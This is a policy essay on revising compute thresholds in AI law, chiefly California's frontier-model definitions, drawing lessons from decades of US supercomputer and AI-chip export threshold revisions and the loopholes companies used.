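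The review covers three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. A change to the first affects the other two. If the legislature raised the compute figure to 10^27, a company whose largest model used 3 × 10^26 operations would stop being a frontier developer. It would no longer have the lighter duties or the heavier ones, however high its revenue. A reviewer who wanted to reduce the burden on such a company but keep some oversight of it would have to propose a new tier.

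The wording of the law points towards an increase, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 was already five times the threshold in 2025. But the law's wider purposes and the department's five criteria allow other recommendations. The department could reasonably recommend keeping 10^26 for reporting and adding a higher threshold, tied to the frontier, for the annual safety framework. It could also recommend no change in the first year, because the law has been in force only since January 2026 and has produced little evidence.

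The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and then one is due every year. In August 2026, California's public register of reports that agencies owe the legislature listed no filing under the entry for this one, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology promised to consider only comments received before 1 June 2026 and reserved the right to publish them all under the senders' names. Publishing them would be a useful check on lobbying because outsiders could compare the companies' requests with the department's recommendations.

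Measured against LawAI's four techniques, California's law has a purpose clause, a fixed review interval and a named reviewer. But the reviewer can't change the threshold, and developers don't have to report their compute totals to it. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold by itself and receives compute totals from providers, but it has no deadline.

California needs a new law to change its threshold. If the legislature passes an ordinary bill on the department's advice in 2027, the new number takes effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. At the growth rates used above, the largest training run will have grown about thirteenfold in that time, and the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen almost sixfold. An urgency bill could take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. New York and Illinois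 also set the threshold at 10^26 by statute, so companies would probably face different numbers in different states until those legislatures acted too.

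## What the revision of computer export thresholds shows

Lawmakers have almost no experience revising compute thresholds for AI models, but the United States has been revising compute thresholds for exported hardware since the early 1990s. It raised one of them seven times in eight years, replaced the measure it used in 2006, and set new thresholds for AI chips in 2022. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Congressional Research Service, which briefs its members, documented the earlier revisions in detail.

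The Commerce Department adopted its first long-lived measure, composite theoretical performance, in 1991, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). It was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Chip makers calculated a rating for each processor, and computer makers did so for each complete system. The rating measured speed, whereas the thresholds in AI laws measure total operations. Exporters needed a licence to sell machines rated above the threshold to certain countries.

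Officials used MTOPS as a proxy for military usefulness because they could know how fast a computer was before it left the country, but not what a buyer in Russia or China would do with it. The proxy was imprecise from the start. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, mention that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958 MTOPS supercomputer, a speed the rules stopped controlling in 1994. A fast computer was also not always enough for military work, since simulating a nuclear explosion takes data from real tests, which few countries have.

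### Seven increases

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 held about 50 countries that concerned the U.S. government but were not under embargo, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table combines figures from McLoughlin and Fergusson with figures from GAO. From 1996 on, it shows the threshold for tier 3.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
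| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | 4.7 times (civilian) |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | 1.8 times (civilian) |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 civilian | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

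Over the decade the threshold roughly doubled each year on average, but it rose unevenly. The civilian figure did not change for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half. It had to rise at some point, because most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 figure.

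### The waiting period

Under the 1996 rules, a company could sell a machine of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country without a licence if the company itself judged the buyer to be civilian. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997) describes later reports that Russian and Chinese military research centres had obtained American supercomputers. Russia had installed 16 IBM machines at the site where Soviet scientists designed the hydrogen bomb.

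Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Defense, Energy or State Department could force a licence application by objecting within ten days. The President could raise the threshold only after sending Congress a report justifying the change and then waiting 180 days. William Reinsch, a Commerce official, thought the wait was too long and predicted that the provision's "absurdity" would soon become obvious, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*.

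In July 1999 the US administration asked to raise the notification threshold for computer exports to 6,500 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the change took effect early in 2000. By then officials already wanted 12,500 MTOPS, which took effect on 14 August 2000. About two weeks later they asked for 28,000 MTOPS, which did not take effect until February 2001.

The licence threshold could move faster. It rose to 28,000 MTOPS as soon as the President announced the increase in August 2000, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) wrote the increase into the regulations in October. For several months, a company selling a 24,000 MTOPS machine to a civilian customer in China needed no licence unless an agency objected, but still had to give notice of the sale and wait.

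Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson date the change to October 2000, but they give the old period as 120 days, which was the wait for removing a country from tier 3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) confirms a wait of 60 days for changing performance levels and 120 days for removing countries.

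The law explains only part of the lag, since the civilian licence figure had already been unchanged for almost two years when Congress acted. When a threshold needs to double every year, a six-month wait leaves it too low by a factor of only about 1.4. The same wait would leave a larger gap in AI, where the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year.

### Raising the number without studying the danger

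The President had to report to Congress on whether other countries sold machines of the proposed speed, every military use such machines could have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO reviewed these reports and repeatedly found them inadequate.

The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses. A study that the Defense and Commerce Departments sponsored in 1998 listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran at 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS, the range the increase was about to release from control. The administration based the new threshold on the computer industry's production plans rather than on military uses. Manufacturers expected a 26,000 MTOPS machine to be widely available in early 2001, so officials set the threshold slightly above that.

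The increase to 190,000 followed the same pattern, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). In August 2001, a coalition of computer companies asked for a change. Officials then justified the new figure by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server by May 2002. Commerce had not done its own study of foreign availability. Defense officials told GAO that the figure was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on military applications.

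Those applications were important. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS, one-nineteenth of the new threshold, would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

The State Department conceded that the analysis had gaps but thought the conclusion was right, because such computers were beyond effective control. This argument has some merit, since a licence requirement can't keep a machine, however dangerous, from a country that can buy it elsewhere, and GAO was asking a narrower question than whether the sales did harm. But the reports treated whether a government can control a machine as if it settled whether the government should worry about it, which is a separate question. A reviewer who raised a danger-based AI threshold just because many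 models now exceed it would make the same mistake.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also found the January 2001 increase inadequately justified, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reached much the same conclusion about the 2006 change. Each change went ahead despite the reporting duty, because the law attached no consequence to a poor report. California's yearly review of its definitions has a related weakness, since legislators may ignore good advice as easily as these officials ignored criticism. A stronger design would let a new threshold take effect only after an independent body had confirmed that the required analysis existed.

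### Linking ordinary machines together

By 2000 a buyer could get round the threshold by clustering, which means connecting many uncontrolled computers so that they work as one. Government and industry specialists had confirmed clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, built from parts anyone could buy, while the licence threshold was 28,000. Clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers. GAO published a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, and called the control system "ineffective" because it applied to machines individually.

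A buyer could also upgrade a single machine after delivery. GAO gives the example of a computer with four processor slots that ships with one processor installed. It is classed as a slow machine when it ships, and its owner adds the other three processors later. This closely resembles an AI model gaining ability from fine-tuning after release.

Agencies disagreed about how much clustering mattered. Clusters were easier to build than to run, and some problems don't divide well among many machines. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of the best stand-alone systems. GAO shifted its emphasis from arguing in 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective to objecting in 2002 that a higher threshold would save countries the effort of building clusters. Commerce responded by quoting the 2000 report.

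The two positions are compatible if the controls caused delay and expense but prevented nothing. The State Department said roughly this when it wrote that most weapons calculations were possible on uncontrolled computers and might just take slightly longer. Critics of AI compute thresholds raise the same objection about products that combine several small models. The 70,000 MTOPS clusters provided evidence for this objection in the case of computers, but nobody has shown that small models working together match a large one on the dangerous tasks.

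MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. In 1997, a group of officials, companies and academics concluded that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and recommended reassessing any such measure every two years.

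GAO collected a dozen alternatives without endorsing any. One was to require licences for any computer fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 most powerful, so the threshold would rise automatically. Kumar and Manning proposed their version of this frontier-linked threshold for AI more than twenty years later. Another alternative was to use a standard speed test, but some in the industry predicted that companies would never agree on one and that designers would find ways around whichever test the government picked.

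### The 2006 replacement

A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments judged MTOPS a poor benchmark, but the government kept it for another decade, partly because the 1997 law named it. When GAO criticised MTOPS in 2002, Commerce replied that it was legally bound to use the measure, and that the United States had rejected a European proposal to abolish it partly for that reason. California, New York and Illinois have written both training compute and the threshold number into statute, so a state agency that came to distrust training compute would also be legally bound to use it.

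The 40 countries then in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed on a replacement formula in December 2005. The United States adopted it in April 2006, after the usual report to Congress and 60-day wait. The statute may therefore have been less of an obstacle than Commerce had claimed.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only operations on long (64-bit) numbers, which scientific work needs. MTOPS had also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors did quickly for sound and video, and this had overstated their scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The formula then multiplied a machine's peak speed by a weight:

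adjusted peak performance = peak 64-bit speed × weight

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suited some important military work, and 0.3 for all other processors. The threshold for tier 3 became 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached it at a peak speed of about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how the two kinds of processor compared over a range of applications.

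AI regulators could also weight raw counts to compare designs more fairly, for example by giving reasoning training a higher weight. But the bureau could compare both kinds of machine by running the same programs on them, and only developers can make that kind of comparison between training methods.

The officials also had to convert lesser thresholds from the old unit to the new one. For several, they found a chip whose old rating matched the old threshold, calculated the chip's new rating and rounded it up. They used Intel's 386 processor, for example, to convert 6 MTOPS to 0.00001 trillion weighted operations per second. According to the 2006 rule, officials had repeatedly overlooked one figure, a 500 MTOPS limit in a section on processing licence applications, so it had stayed the same while the main threshold rose. The European Commission has avoided this problem by defining its fallback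 cutoff for modified models as a third of the legal threshold, so the cutoff changes whenever the threshold does.

### From computers to AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department set a new kind of threshold, aimed at chips for training AI. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition addressed clustering directly, because thousands of chips can train a large model together only if they exchange data quickly.

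Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by 16, and its links ran at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered them the H800, a version of its newer H100 with slower links. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by reducing link speed, which its customers needed less than calculating speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

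In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange condition but kept the threshold of 4,800, so both redesigned chips now needed a licence. It called the measure "total processing performance" and added a second one, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a company could have cut a restricted chip in half and sold the halves in pairs. Half an A100 would have a total processing performance of only 2,496 but the same density as the whole chip, about 6.0. The rule applied to chips with a density of 5.92 or more if their total processing performance was at least 1,600.

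Nvidia responded with the H20, which was much slower at calculation and stayed below the new limits, but had very fast memory, which helps greatly in running finished models for users. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. In January 2026 the department eased its policy, agreeing to consider some sales to China case by case if the chip's total processing performance was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials had changed their policy on these sales several times in the previous year, so anyone applying the figures should check that they are current.

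Nvidia took about a month to announce the A800, and the Commerce Department took nearly a year to close the loophole. A developer near a threshold of 10^26 operations has similar ways to stay below it, such as distillation or longer inference, and state legislatures are unlikely to react faster than the department did.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Chip makers publish the speed of their chips because customers want to know it. Competitors can test the claim, and one calculation covers every unit sold. A training run, by contrast, happens once, inside a company that usually keeps the inputs secret, and an inspector cannot read the total compute from anything it leaves behind.

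Officials can also inspect hardware in person, though this is harder than it sounds. GAO's 1999 review, *Export Controls*, reported that Commerce had checked 104 exported computers on site and found no problems, but had yet to verify 286 others, nearly two-thirds of them exports to China. By 2002 more than 700 checks in China were outstanding because the Chinese government dictated the schedule. Even when inspectors get access, they can confirm where a machine is but not everything it has calculated.

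The export officials had another advantage over AI regulators but made little use of it. The American government ran many of the military applications itself, so it had a list of them with the computer speeds at which they had run. The list was only a rough guide, as its compilers warned, because a problem solved on a fast machine might also have been solvable on a slower one. No such list exists for AI, so an AI regulator has a better excuse for starting from the market.

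The harm from leaving a threshold too low also differs. An American computer company that had to wait for a licence could lose the sale to a foreign rival, and fear of this drove much of the hurry to raise the thresholds in 2000 and 2002. California's duties don't delay sales in that way, so legislators there can wait for the analysis before they raise the threshold.
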